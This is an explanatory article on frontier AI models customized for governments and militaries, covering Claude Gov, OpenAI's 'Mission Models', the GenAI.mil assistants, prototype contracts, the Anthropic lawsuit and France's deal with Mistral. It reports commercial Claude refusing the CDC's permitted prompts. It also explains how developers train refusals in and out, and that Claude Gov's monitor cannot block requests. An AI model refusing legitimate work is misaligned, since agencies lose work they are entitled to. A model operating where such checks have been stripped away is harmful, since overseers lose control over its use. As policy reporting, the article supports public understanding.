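# Customized frontier AI models for governments and militaries

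## What a government version of a frontier model is

A government version of a frontier AI model is a copy of a general-purpose model that its developer has trained or configured for government users and does not offer to the public. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Since 2024 they have sold their models to US defense and intelligence agencies. Some of these models decline fewer requests than the public versions, run on networks cut off from the internet, or come with looser rules about what the buyer may do.

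The best-documented case is Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security agencies. Much about it is public because Anthropic sued the government in March 2026 in a dispute over those rules, and the lawsuit put emails and sworn declarations on the record. Far less is known about what the other companies supply.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. That same year, defense and intelligence staff on classified networks were using Claude Gov, which Anthropic had trained to refuse less. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the CDC episode in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She attributed the refusals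 to the agency's use of the general commercial model "rather than a specially tailored Claude Gov model". Her order gives no example of a refused prompt. A reasonable guess is that the prompts concerned biology, because commercial models are most cautious about dangerous pathogens, which the CDC deals with daily.

Anthropic told the court that once it learned of the problem, it promptly worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. In an email to the Department of Defense during contract talks that winter, the company described the issue as "almost resolved". Government lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even careless, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

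### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. They do this by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. At this stage, the model does not consistently refuse any kind of request.

A model learns to refuse harmful requests through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Some examples pair a request with a good answer, while others pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. For each example, the training procedure measures how probable the model makes the wanted reply, then shifts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. Developers also have people or other models score different answers to the same prompt, and train the model toward the answers that score well. After many of these small shifts, the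 model will usually refuse requests that resemble the harmful examples.

A model's refusals are not fully predictable. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the filing that opened the lawsuit, explains that a model draws its responses from a probability distribution instead of following predefined rules, so the same prompt can produce two different responses. One of them may be a refusal. The model contains no list of forbidden topics that an engineer could edit. The boundary between harmful and harmless requests is also blurry, and developers sometimes get it wrong, so the model answers some harmful requests and refuses harmless ones that look similar. For example, a member of the public who pastes a page marked "Top Secret" into a chatbot is probably sharing a leak, so caution makes sense, but a cleared analyst who does the same is doing her job.

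To make the model refuse less, the developer fine-tunes it again. It collects requests like those analysts make, pairs each with a useful answer instead of a refusal, and trains the model until it reliably gives useful answers. In its complaint, Anthropic described a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks" that was less likely to refuse work such as threat analysis or support for military operations. When Anthropic announced the Claude Gov models in 2025, it also said that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

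A lighter method is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model's operator places before every user's text. The operator might write, for example, that the users are government epidemiologists. Such instructions can make a model more forthcoming without new training, but only within the limits set by its earlier training.

### The three layers of protection

Judge Lin described three layers of protection on commercial Claude: training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. A developer can loosen any one of them without changing the others.

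A model keeps the behavior it learned in training wherever it runs. If a contractor copies the parameters onto a machine in a sealed building, the learned refusals are copied too. This makes training the most durable of the protections, but also the one that takes the most work to adjust for a single customer.

Real-time safeguards are separate software that monitors a model's activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene when it detects something the developer considers harmful. Together with other filters and monitors, they make up the safety stack. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's commercial model downgraded or rejected some requests, and that the company cited national security as one reason, since it did not want foreign adversaries using Claude to optimize their chips. The Northern District of California found that Claude Gov retains only a limited monitor that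 records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block a request or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

A usage policy is a contractual promise by customers not to use the model for listed purposes. According to Anthropic, its public policy prohibits many uses, including designing weapons, exploiting cyber vulnerabilities and surveilling people without their consent. Government customers get an addendum that removes some of these limits. For example, it lets them analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence, and by January 2026 the terms for the Department also permitted offensive cyber operations. Those terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called the policy a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

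Because the layers are independent, they may not match. If a contract permits offensive cyber work but the agency has the public model, the model will refuse tasks the analyst is entitled to do. If the developer has trained the refusals away but the contract still forbids the work, only the customer's promise prevents it. An objection can also apply to one layer and not the others. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that the CTO, Emil Michael, complained to CNBC that Claude models have a "different policy preference" built into them. Changing the contract would not address that complaint, because it is about training.

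### Networks and security levels

Where a model runs is separate from how it behaves. US agencies may put data only on systems that the government has approved for data of that sensitivity, and there are different levels of approval.

For cloud services the basic scheme is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. Its "High" grade is for unclassified data whose loss would do severe damage. The Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, adds a scale of its own, the Impact Levels:

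| Impact Level | What the cloud service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information: material that is not secret but that agencies must protect, such as personnel records or some technical data |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Information classified up to Secret |

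This scale stops below Top Secret material, which is kept on clouds that the intelligence agencies approve separately. In June 2025 Claude received authorization for FedRAMP High and for Levels 4 and 5, which Lin described as the highest certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. These authorizations do not cover classified networks.

A classified network is a government network for secret information with no connection to the public internet. Its users cannot reach a chatbot on the developer's servers, so someone with the right approvals has to host a copy of the model inside the network. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, did this for Claude. Lin dated the arrangement to November 2024 in the court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The isolation also affects safeguards, because a monitor that normally reports to the developer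 cannot send its reports outside the network.

Companies also need clearance to support classified projects, and the Department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance applies to the company and does not assess how the model will respond to a prompt. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with the product who said Claude Gov could operate in top secret settings. Lin's injunction order gives firmer support, citing a sworn declaration that Claude Gov can analyze documents marked "Top Secret".

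### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

When an agency "gets" a frontier model, the phrase may describe any of four arrangements, and they differ in which protections change.

Most commonly, the agency uses an ordinary model on a government-approved cloud. Government customers could already use two standard models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud service before Claude Gov was announced in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW. The approval protects the agency's data but doesn't change the model's answers, so the CDC could be a federal customer in good standing and still run into refusals. The ordinary model is enough for plenty of government work. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration told NOTUS that there was no substitute for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a standard commercial release, for serious scientific work.

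A specially trained version has different parameters from the public model. Claude Gov is the clearest example, and Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, claimed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first to provide custom models to national security customers. Product names don't reliably show whether a model was specially trained. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic limited Claude Gov to people working in classified environments. Two months later, according to the Northern District of California, the company and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government, most of whose staff never use a classified network. It is unclear whether the three branches were to receive the same retrained model.

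Another version is the ordinary model with looser terms. The developer rewrites the contract and perhaps switches off some filters, but does no further training. The trade publication Built In reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted guardrails for government users on unclassified systems. "Guardrails" can mean terms, filters or trained behavior, and the difference matters because a model whose training is unchanged will still refuse some requests even if the contract allows them. When the Department asked Anthropic in late 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's in-house AI platform, it was asking for a change of terms.

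An agency can customize an open-weight model with almost no involvement from the developer. The developer publishes the parameters, and the agency can download them, fine-tune them on its own machines with its own secret examples, and run the result on any network it likes, all without the developer's approval or knowledge. The agency can remove trained refusals, and there are no real-time safeguards unless it builds them. The developer's only remaining protection is the license. The license terms of Meta's Llama models, for instance, barred military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. One drawback for agencies is that open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones.

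### Main events since January 2024

The entries on company policies come from the companies' published documents. The other entries come from Judge Lin's two orders and Anthropic's complaint, unless a line cites another source.

- January 2024: OpenAI removes a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy.
- November 2024: Meta opens its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors.
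- November 2024: US intelligence and defense agencies begin using Claude through Palantir.
- February 2025: Google drops from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.
- March 2025: The Department begins using Claude Gov.
- June 5, 2025: Anthropic announces Claude Gov, by the date in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic launches Claude Gov models for national security*.
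- June 2025: Claude receives authorization for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5.
- July 2025: The Department announces agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- August 2025: Anthropic and the General Services Administration announce a deal covering all three branches of government.
- Fall 2025: The Department asks Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions.
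- January 9, 2026: Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into the Department's AI contracts.
- February 27, 2026: President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- March 3, 2026: Hegseth signs two letters, under two different statutes, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that shuts a company out of defense work.
- March 9, 2026: Anthropic sues.
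- March 26, 2026: Judge Lin blocks the President's order and one of the two designations.
- April 8, 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington declines to pause the other designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).
- August 27, 2026: Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- September 25, 2026: The Washington court upholds the designation before it, with one judge dissenting, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

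## How the contracts work and what each side receives

In summer 2025, the Department signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which are outside the ordinary procurement rules. News reports often describe them as $200 million contracts, but that is the most the Department may pay each company. When it signed with OpenAI, it committed about 1 percent of that amount.

### From a call for proposals to production

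US agencies ordinarily buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of rules on bidding, pricing, accounting and audits. Complying is slow and expensive, so companies that sell mainly to the public often avoid defense work. Congress has therefore let the Department of Defense make some deals, known as "other transactions", without most of those rules. For prototypes, officials rely on a section of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*.

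To use this authority, an official needs a project that counts as a prototype. The legal definition is broad enough to include new business processes and pilots of commercial technology for defense purposes, so an office can buy a trial of an existing chatbot this way.

The official also usually needs a "nontraditional defense contractor" to take part, which is roughly a company that has not done defense work under the government's full cost-accounting rules in the past year. The company can be any size. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records, lists OpenAI as a large business and records significant nontraditional participation in its agreement. If no nontraditional contractor takes part, the deal generally has to involve only small businesses, get a third of its funding from outside the federal government, or have a senior official's written finding that the circumstances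 are exceptional.

Officials must choose partners competitively "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves them some discretion. The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) ran the 2025 awards. HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as competed but does not give the number of bidders. DefenseScoop reported that the CDAO was not fully open about whether or how it had vetted the four models for safety before the awards.

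The size of the deal determines who has to approve it. If the Department expects a prototype to cost more than $100 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that this kind of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must approve the agreement and give the defense committees in Congress 30 days' notice. These thresholds apply to each project separately, so the four agreements, at $200 million each, did not trigger the notice despite their combined ceiling of $800 million.

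An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine the company's records so that Congress can check the spending afterward. Companies that have had no other auditable government agreement in the previous year are exempt, and the contracting office can waive the clause if it tells Congress why.

The Department may buy the finished product from the same company without a new competition if it originally chose the company competitively and judges that the company successfully completed the prototype. The original call for proposals need not have mentioned production. For a production deal above $100 million, a senior official must certify that the arrangement is essential to critical national security objectives and must inform the defense committees.

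This makes a small prototype award more valuable than its cash amount. The Department could buy in bulk from a developer it included in 2025 without giving those it left out a chance to bid. But it signed four rival companies, so it can still make them compete with each other.

### What the $200 million means

A ceiling limits what the Department may spend under an agreement but does not oblige it to spend anything. The Department becomes bound to pay when it obligates money, meaning it legally commits particular funds to the agreement. The notice of OpenAI's award in June 2025, which HigherGov reproduces, lists a ceiling of $200,000,000 and an obligation of $1,999,998 from that year's research budget, about 1 percent of the ceiling.

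A later change raised the obligation by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. That left $198,000,001 of the ceiling uncommitted. HigherGov gives no reason for the one-dollar increase.

EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reproduces a notice, dated July 14, 2025, that lists the same ceiling and initial $1,999,998 as OpenAI's for a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is probably the entity xAI contracts through, since the Department announced its awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI that day, but the notice does not mention xAI. If all four developers received the same amount at signing, the Department committed a total of $7,999,992 against combined ceilings of $800 million.

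Public records may not show everything the companies have earned since. HigherGov's entry, last updated on March 31, 2026, still shows less than $2 million for OpenAI, a month after an amendment extended the company's work to classified networks. The Department may be paying for that work through another contract, or may not have reported the payments. The journalist Jack Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, reports that prototype agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site, because they fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. He also found a separate contract under which OpenAI trains staff at Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare organization, to use AI platforms. It was worth $3.5 million, about 75 percent more than the sum committed under the "$200 million" deal.

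### What the companies agreed to do

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* has the best evidence about the work itself. The news site sued the Department under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages, including the original agreements with all four companies and later amendments. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages.

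The released documents may contain errors. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the outlet had requested only final, signed documents, but the Department and OpenAI later said that a text calling for models with "minimal refusal rates" was a draft released by mistake. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses in its articles.

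All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve the military's advantage or its decisions, in areas from combat to logistics. When OpenAI won its award, a CDAO official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the aim was to go beyond the Department's existing chat tools and try out AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision. The agreements also gave the companies a good deal of advisory work:

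- They help the Department find military uses for their models, through case studies of current and likely future applications. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reported that OpenAI's own suggestions included analyzing acquisition data and supporting cyber defense.
- They refine their models for real problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.
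- They forecast risks, predicting what dangers the next models or features might bring, so that these don't take the Department by surprise.
- Their engineers and policy experts join officials in tabletop exercises, in which the participants talk through a simulated crisis and decide what they would do.
- They give seminars and technical briefings. Google's tasks include seminars on responsible AI and briefings, some of them classified, on how US adversaries use AI.

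In an amendment dated February 27, 2026, OpenAI also agreed to place its own engineers within the military to help staff set up and use its system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. An engineer there can see which requests fail and adjust the software in response, so the developer continues to influence the system after delivery. The amendment does not show how many engineers have gone, or whether any work on targeting.

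Later versions of the agreements added other products and services, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. She noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken of firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The documents do show close cooperation, but they are weaker evidence about weapons, because "autonomous systems" in the published wording could equally refer to supply vehicles or software agents.

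Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, sees a conflict of interest when companies assess the dangers of their own products. She told The Intercept that their risk forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have favored speculative dangers that suit the companies. The Department still has a sound reason to ask for the forecasts, since developers know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. Officials could use the forecasts as early warnings and also have independent testers evaluate the models.

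### What flows back to the developers

The agreements include a two-way "information sharing" provision. The Department may brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faces, and how their technology might apply to its problems. It may also share benchmark datasets (test questions or tasks that measure how well a model does a particular job) and its plans for adopting AI.

These datasets have commercial value because a developer that knows how the Department measures good intelligence analysis can train its model toward that measure, and will be better placed when the Department chooses what to put into production. Such training could also make the scores less informative, because a model can do well on a test it has trained on without being as good at the underlying work. The Intercept does not report whether a company may use what it learns to improve the products it sells to others.

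The companies also gain a chance to influence policy. All four agreed to give feedback on the Department's strategies for adopting frontier AI, and Google's agreement describes the company's role as helping to "inform" that strategy. The companies have a financial interest in the advice they give, since they stand to profit if the Department adopts more AI. The agreements don't give them a vote, though, and the published accounts don't identify any decision that their advice changed.

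OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes another channel, a working group the Department plans to form with leaders from AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational offices. OpenAI will take part. The company also says it asked the Department to offer the same terms to all AI companies.

### Other ways the government buys the same models

Before the prototype agreements, agencies were already buying frontier models through intermediaries, as they did with Claude through Palantir and Amazon. An agency that buys this way deals mainly with the contractor, and the model's price may not be listed separately from the price of the larger system.

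One such system is Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining battlefield data and identifying targets. Poulson wrote that the US military used Maven for targeting in its campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026, and that Claude was the language model supporting Maven. A model that is supplied as part of another company's product can therefore end up closer to combat than one bought directly from its developer.

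CDAO's (2025) announcement of the prototype awards listed several of these indirect routes, none of which depended on the new agreements. Combatant commands could use various models through an Army workspace run on software from the company Ask Sage, and other staff could use models embedded in Maven and in Advana, the Department's data-analysis platform.

Civilian agencies have had some very cheap offers. In August 2025, the General Services Administration arranged for OpenAI to offer ChatGPT to federal executive agencies for one dollar each for a year. That month it also made a deal with Anthropic that priced Claude at a dollar. At that price the companies were paying to win customers, as software firms do with free trials. Dawn's *US defence department awards contracts to Google, Musk’s xAI* reported that xAI's "Grok for Government" products were for federal, state and local agencies as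 well as national security customers.

The route with the most users is GenAI.mil, which the Department opened to service members, civilian staff and contractors in December 2025, at first with Google's Gemini. In early 2026, the War Department announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that OpenAI would join. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil launched about half a year later, on August 31, and that staff could use it for controlled unclassified information. xAI's Grok joined at about the same time, and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the potential audience at 3 million people.

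By the Department's figures, adoption has been fast. The platform passed one million unique users in two months, and CDAO later reported more than 1.6 million in its first six months. On September 22, 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million personnel had used it. He said that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, whereas only about 80,000 people in the Department had used such tools at the start of the second Trump administration (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

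Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported an even higher count from a top Department official. The figures can't both be right if they count the same thing, because a platform can't have more users in one week than it has had in total. Mazol's total may have been out of date, or the weekly figure may have counted accounts or sessions. Either way, more than half of the Department's workforce has at least tried the platform. User counts don't measure how much useful work people do with it. The CDAO has said that GenAI.mil cuts many tasks from months to days, but it gave no measurements with that claim.

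Mazol said the Department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks, and on those for its most restricted programs. Money and hardware may slow this down. Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, warned at the same conference that there was not enough computing capacity. He wanted the Department to choose models of the right size for each task to reduce running costs.

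### The French agreement with Mistral

France's armed forces ministry has chosen a domestic developer, Paris-based Mistral AI, for a framework agreement (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). Such an agreement sets the terms on which a buyer can place orders over several years. This one covers the armed forces, the ministry's other services, and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees it. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* gave the term as three years from December 2025. The ministry has not disclosed the value.

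AMIAD and Mistral began cooperating in March 2025, when they signed a memorandum that the French Ministry of the Armed Forces described as a step toward a strategic partnership. Mistral has said that it will run its products on French infrastructure and fine-tune models on defense data, so the customization involves both how the models are trained and where they run. Like the American developers, Mistral provides more than software. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images.

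Army Recognition, a defense news site, expected the agreement to speed up staff work such as summarizing reports and translating manuals, uses it inferred from Mistral's product range. Later, *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) listed other uses, drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions, as well as work with Pendragon, a French military robotics unit.

The main difference from the American deals is France's concern about depending on foreign suppliers. The US government can choose among several domestic frontier developers, whereas France has chosen one domestic company, Mistral, and keeps the systems on French territory. This protects its data and guards against a foreign supplier cutting off access, but gives the ministry less leverage over Mistral on price or quality.

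### How this differs from being a large corporate customer

Any rich customer can get some of these benefits. A large bank can negotiate a discount, keep its data out of training, fine-tune some models on its own documents and pay for the developer's engineers to work in its offices. If it uses a model for sensitive work, it will probably also tell the developer about its plans and problems. Judging by the published terms, the Department has bought an expensive version of ordinary corporate service in these respects.

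Government customers can get changes from developers that corporate customers cannot. A bank cannot buy Claude Gov or get the looser usage terms that Anthropic gave the Department. The Department also gets help anticipating the risks of future models. A corporate customer might see a product roadmap, but a developer has less reason to run threat exercises for it.

The government can also get a price that ordinary companies can't, such as Claude for a dollar. A developer that accepts so little must expect something else in return, such as future contracts or goodwill. Some of the Department's money also pays for development, so the government helps shape a product before it exists, while most companies buy what is already on sale.

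The government can also keep the terms secret and use powers that no private buyer has to penalize a supplier. A bank in a dispute with a developer can cancel its contract, but when Anthropic refused the Department's terms for classified networks, the Department designated it a supply-chain risk.

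## How the models are changed for government users

Agencies want their own versions of frontier models partly because developers train the public versions to be careful with strangers, so they decline work that is an ordinary part of an agency's job. For example, the consumer version of OpenAI's ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize drone strikes. That is a sensible response to a member of the public, but an officer planning an air campaign has to decide which targets to strike first.

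The same caution can interfere with other legitimate tasks. An intelligence analyst may need an exact translation of a bomb-making manual that soldiers found in a raid. A cyber defender may need working attack code to test whether an agency's own computers would withstand it. A military lawyer may need an estimate of how many civilians a planned strike would kill. A public model may refuse such requests, or answer but leave out important details, which can be worse because the user may not notice.

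A developer might want its government model to answer a prompt that its public model refuses, because cleared staff have passed background checks and work under supervision, so they are probably much less likely to misuse the answer. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose an answer gives an honest user 1 unit of benefit and does 1,000 units of harm if misused. The model should then refuse if more than about one in 1,000 of the people who send that prompt would misuse the answer. If the share is one in 200 among the public and one in 100,000 among cleared analysts, the public model should refuse and the government version should answer.

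This reasoning covers only the danger that comes from the person asking. Some refusals also protect people from the model's mistakes, and a user's security clearance doesn't make the model more accurate, so a wrong target list is just as dangerous when an officer requests it. The reasoning also leaves out misuse that the agency itself orders, which cleared staff might carry out as part of their jobs.

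### Claude Gov

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, three months after the Department began using it, the company listed three improvements besides fewer refusals of classified material:

- The models have a better understanding of intelligence and defense documents.
- They are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security.
- They are better at interpreting complex cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis.

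These three require skills that a developer has to teach with different examples from those that reduce refusals. For example, an intelligence report may grade a claim "B2", which in a common NATO scheme means the source is usually reliable and the claim is probably true. A model that doesn't know the scheme may ignore the grade and summarize the claim as fact. Fine-tuning on correctly interpreted reports can fix that. Languages are harder to teach because some dialects rarely appear in the public text that models learn from, so the developer has to find or commission more text in those dialects.

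Anthropic said it built the models based on direct feedback from government customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Department uses Claude, so users have to report which requests failed. If those requests are secret, someone probably has to write unclassified imitations that Anthropic's ordinary training staff can use.

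The announcement included no test scores and no description of the training data, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvements were. The court record has some indirect evidence. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the negotiations over usage restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Three days before he moved against the company, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told its representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Customers evidently valued the model, but their praise doesn't show how often it refuses requests or which ones it still refuses.

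In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the values and behavior the company wants from the model. Anthropic uses the document to write and grade training examples, so it is the closest thing to a public specification of how Claude should behave. Anthropic wrote it for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and said that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit this constitution". For those models, the company promised only to keep evaluating how best to make them meet the document's core objectives.

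The passage does not name Claude Gov but almost certainly applies to it, since Claude Gov is a specialized model that isn't available to the public. Anthropic did not explain which parts of the constitution such models depart from. The departure could be small, with a model keeping all the same values but speaking more frankly because it assumes its user is a cleared analyst. It could also be larger, with some of the public model's commitments removed. Outsiders can prompt public Claude to check whether it follows the constitution, but nobody outside the classified networks can check Claude Gov this way.

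### OpenAI's "Mission Models"

The evidence about OpenAI comes from disputed contract text that The Intercept obtained, an expansion of the 2025 prototype agreement numbered P00003. Under it, OpenAI was to deliver, among other things, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The text defines Mission Models as OpenAI models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't identify the problem sets or the kinds of request that the models should stop refusing.

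OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026. The dispute is about whether the signed version contained the refusal wording.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the released text appeared to be an early draft from the Department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Department had agreed to remove it.

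The government changed its account of the text. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Department first confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in the Department's research and engineering office, then suggested the text might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He promised a full explanation but stopped responding. Days later the lawyer said the text "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date. Department spokesperson Jacob Bliss later said the phrase "minimal refusal rates" did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

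The February 27 amendment, which covers classified networks, keeps the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

OpenAI's account is plausible. A draft and the final version of an amendment can carry the same number, so the February 6 signature is consistent with that account. A false denial would also be risky while a lawsuit might still reveal the signed text. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of the released pages was marked as a draft, and the government withdrew its confirmation only after OpenAI heard about the release. The government could settle the matter by releasing the signed version, which it had not done when The Intercept published its account in September 2026.

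On either account, the Department wanted models with minimal refusals and put the request in writing, since OpenAI's own denial describes the wording as the Department's proposal. The February 27 agreement also includes some task involving Mission Models, because the heading remains in the text. The documents don't show that OpenAI agreed to minimal refusals or built such a model.

They don't rule it out either. Bliss's statement concerned one phrase in active contracts, and a contract could specify the same thing in different words. A contract could also set no target and leave engineers to reduce refusals as users complained. The blacked-out text may define Mission Models more cautiously, or it may not define them.

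"Minimal refusal rates" would be hard to enforce even as a signed term. A refusal rate is the share of requests a model refuses, so it depends on which requests the tester chooses. A model that refuses 3 percent of test prompts overall might refuse almost none about drafting memos and most about planning strikes. A usable clause would have to specify the test prompts and the requests that the model should still refuse, and the released text specifies neither.

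Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". She would be right if OpenAI supplied no filters, monitors or contract limits, but a model that rarely refuses can still be used with these safeguards.

OpenAI treats a model's trained behavior as a safeguard. Its principles for national security partnerships listed "model behavior specifications" among its protections, along with contract terms and customer oversight. Evans told The Intercept that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its announced red lines. A model with minimal refusals would be hard to reconcile with that statement, unless it still refused those uses. OpenAI has said that its researchers with security clearances will stay involved in the classified work. They could check what the model still refuses, but their findings would probably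 be secret.

### The assistants on GenAI.mil

Most government users of these models work outside classified networks, using the unclassified assistants on the GenAI.mil portal. MeriTalk described ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, the two assistants that joined the portal on August 31, 2026, as "military-specific versions". The published descriptions mainly cover how the models are packaged, including where they run, what data they may handle and which features come with them.

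For ChatGPT Mil, the Department of War promised a "familiar commercial experience" inside its own secure environment. The main features are chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are assistants that users set up with standing instructions and attached documents. It is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administrative work. The Department's announcement does not mention special training or refusals.

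Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on the military version began in February, and that in June an OpenAI official still expected it to launch in early July. A defense official said controlled unclassified information cannot go into a commercial model, so engineers built ChatGPT Mil in a separate environment. A former official who had helped test models for the portal called the process "arduous". The team has to find computing resources, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's computing, builds the environment. The National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

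All of that is compatible with an unchanged model, since a "separate" model can be an identical copy of the commercial one running on different servers.

In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI announced a "custom version of ChatGPT" with safeguards "at the model and platform level", which it described as "supporting all lawful uses". Safeguards at the model level usually mean trained behavior, so OpenAI may have adjusted the model's refusals to keep them from blocking lawful work. It may equally have meant that the ordinary safeguards would not interfere with the office tasks it listed, such as summarizing policy and drafting procurement documents. Anyone with access to both versions could investigate by giving them the same few hundred prompts and comparing how often each refused.

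There is also less need to retrain the models on the GenAI.mil portal, because a public model rarely refuses tasks like reconciling supply records. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use the portal's models for combat, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat anyway because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power.

The Department of War's launch announcement for Grok for Government listed the supplier as Starshield AI, named after the government business of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. It described a choice of reasoning modes, which control how long the model works on an answer, along with workspaces, saved projects and reusable "playbooks" for recording how an office does things, but did not mention retraining the model. It gave market research for buyers and supply chain management as example uses.

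xAI, the company that developed Grok, had earlier promised more. When it opened its government business in July 2025, xAI (2025) offered custom models for national security and scientific work to "specific customers", and partnerships to build versions for particular missions. That December, in xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), it called the systems chosen for GenAI.mil "specially designed" for military and national security users. The details in that announcement were closer to a commercial product: xAI's models, its software for running agents, a research platform, and live information from the social network X. The announcement had a separate promise for classified work, a family of "government-optimized foundation models".

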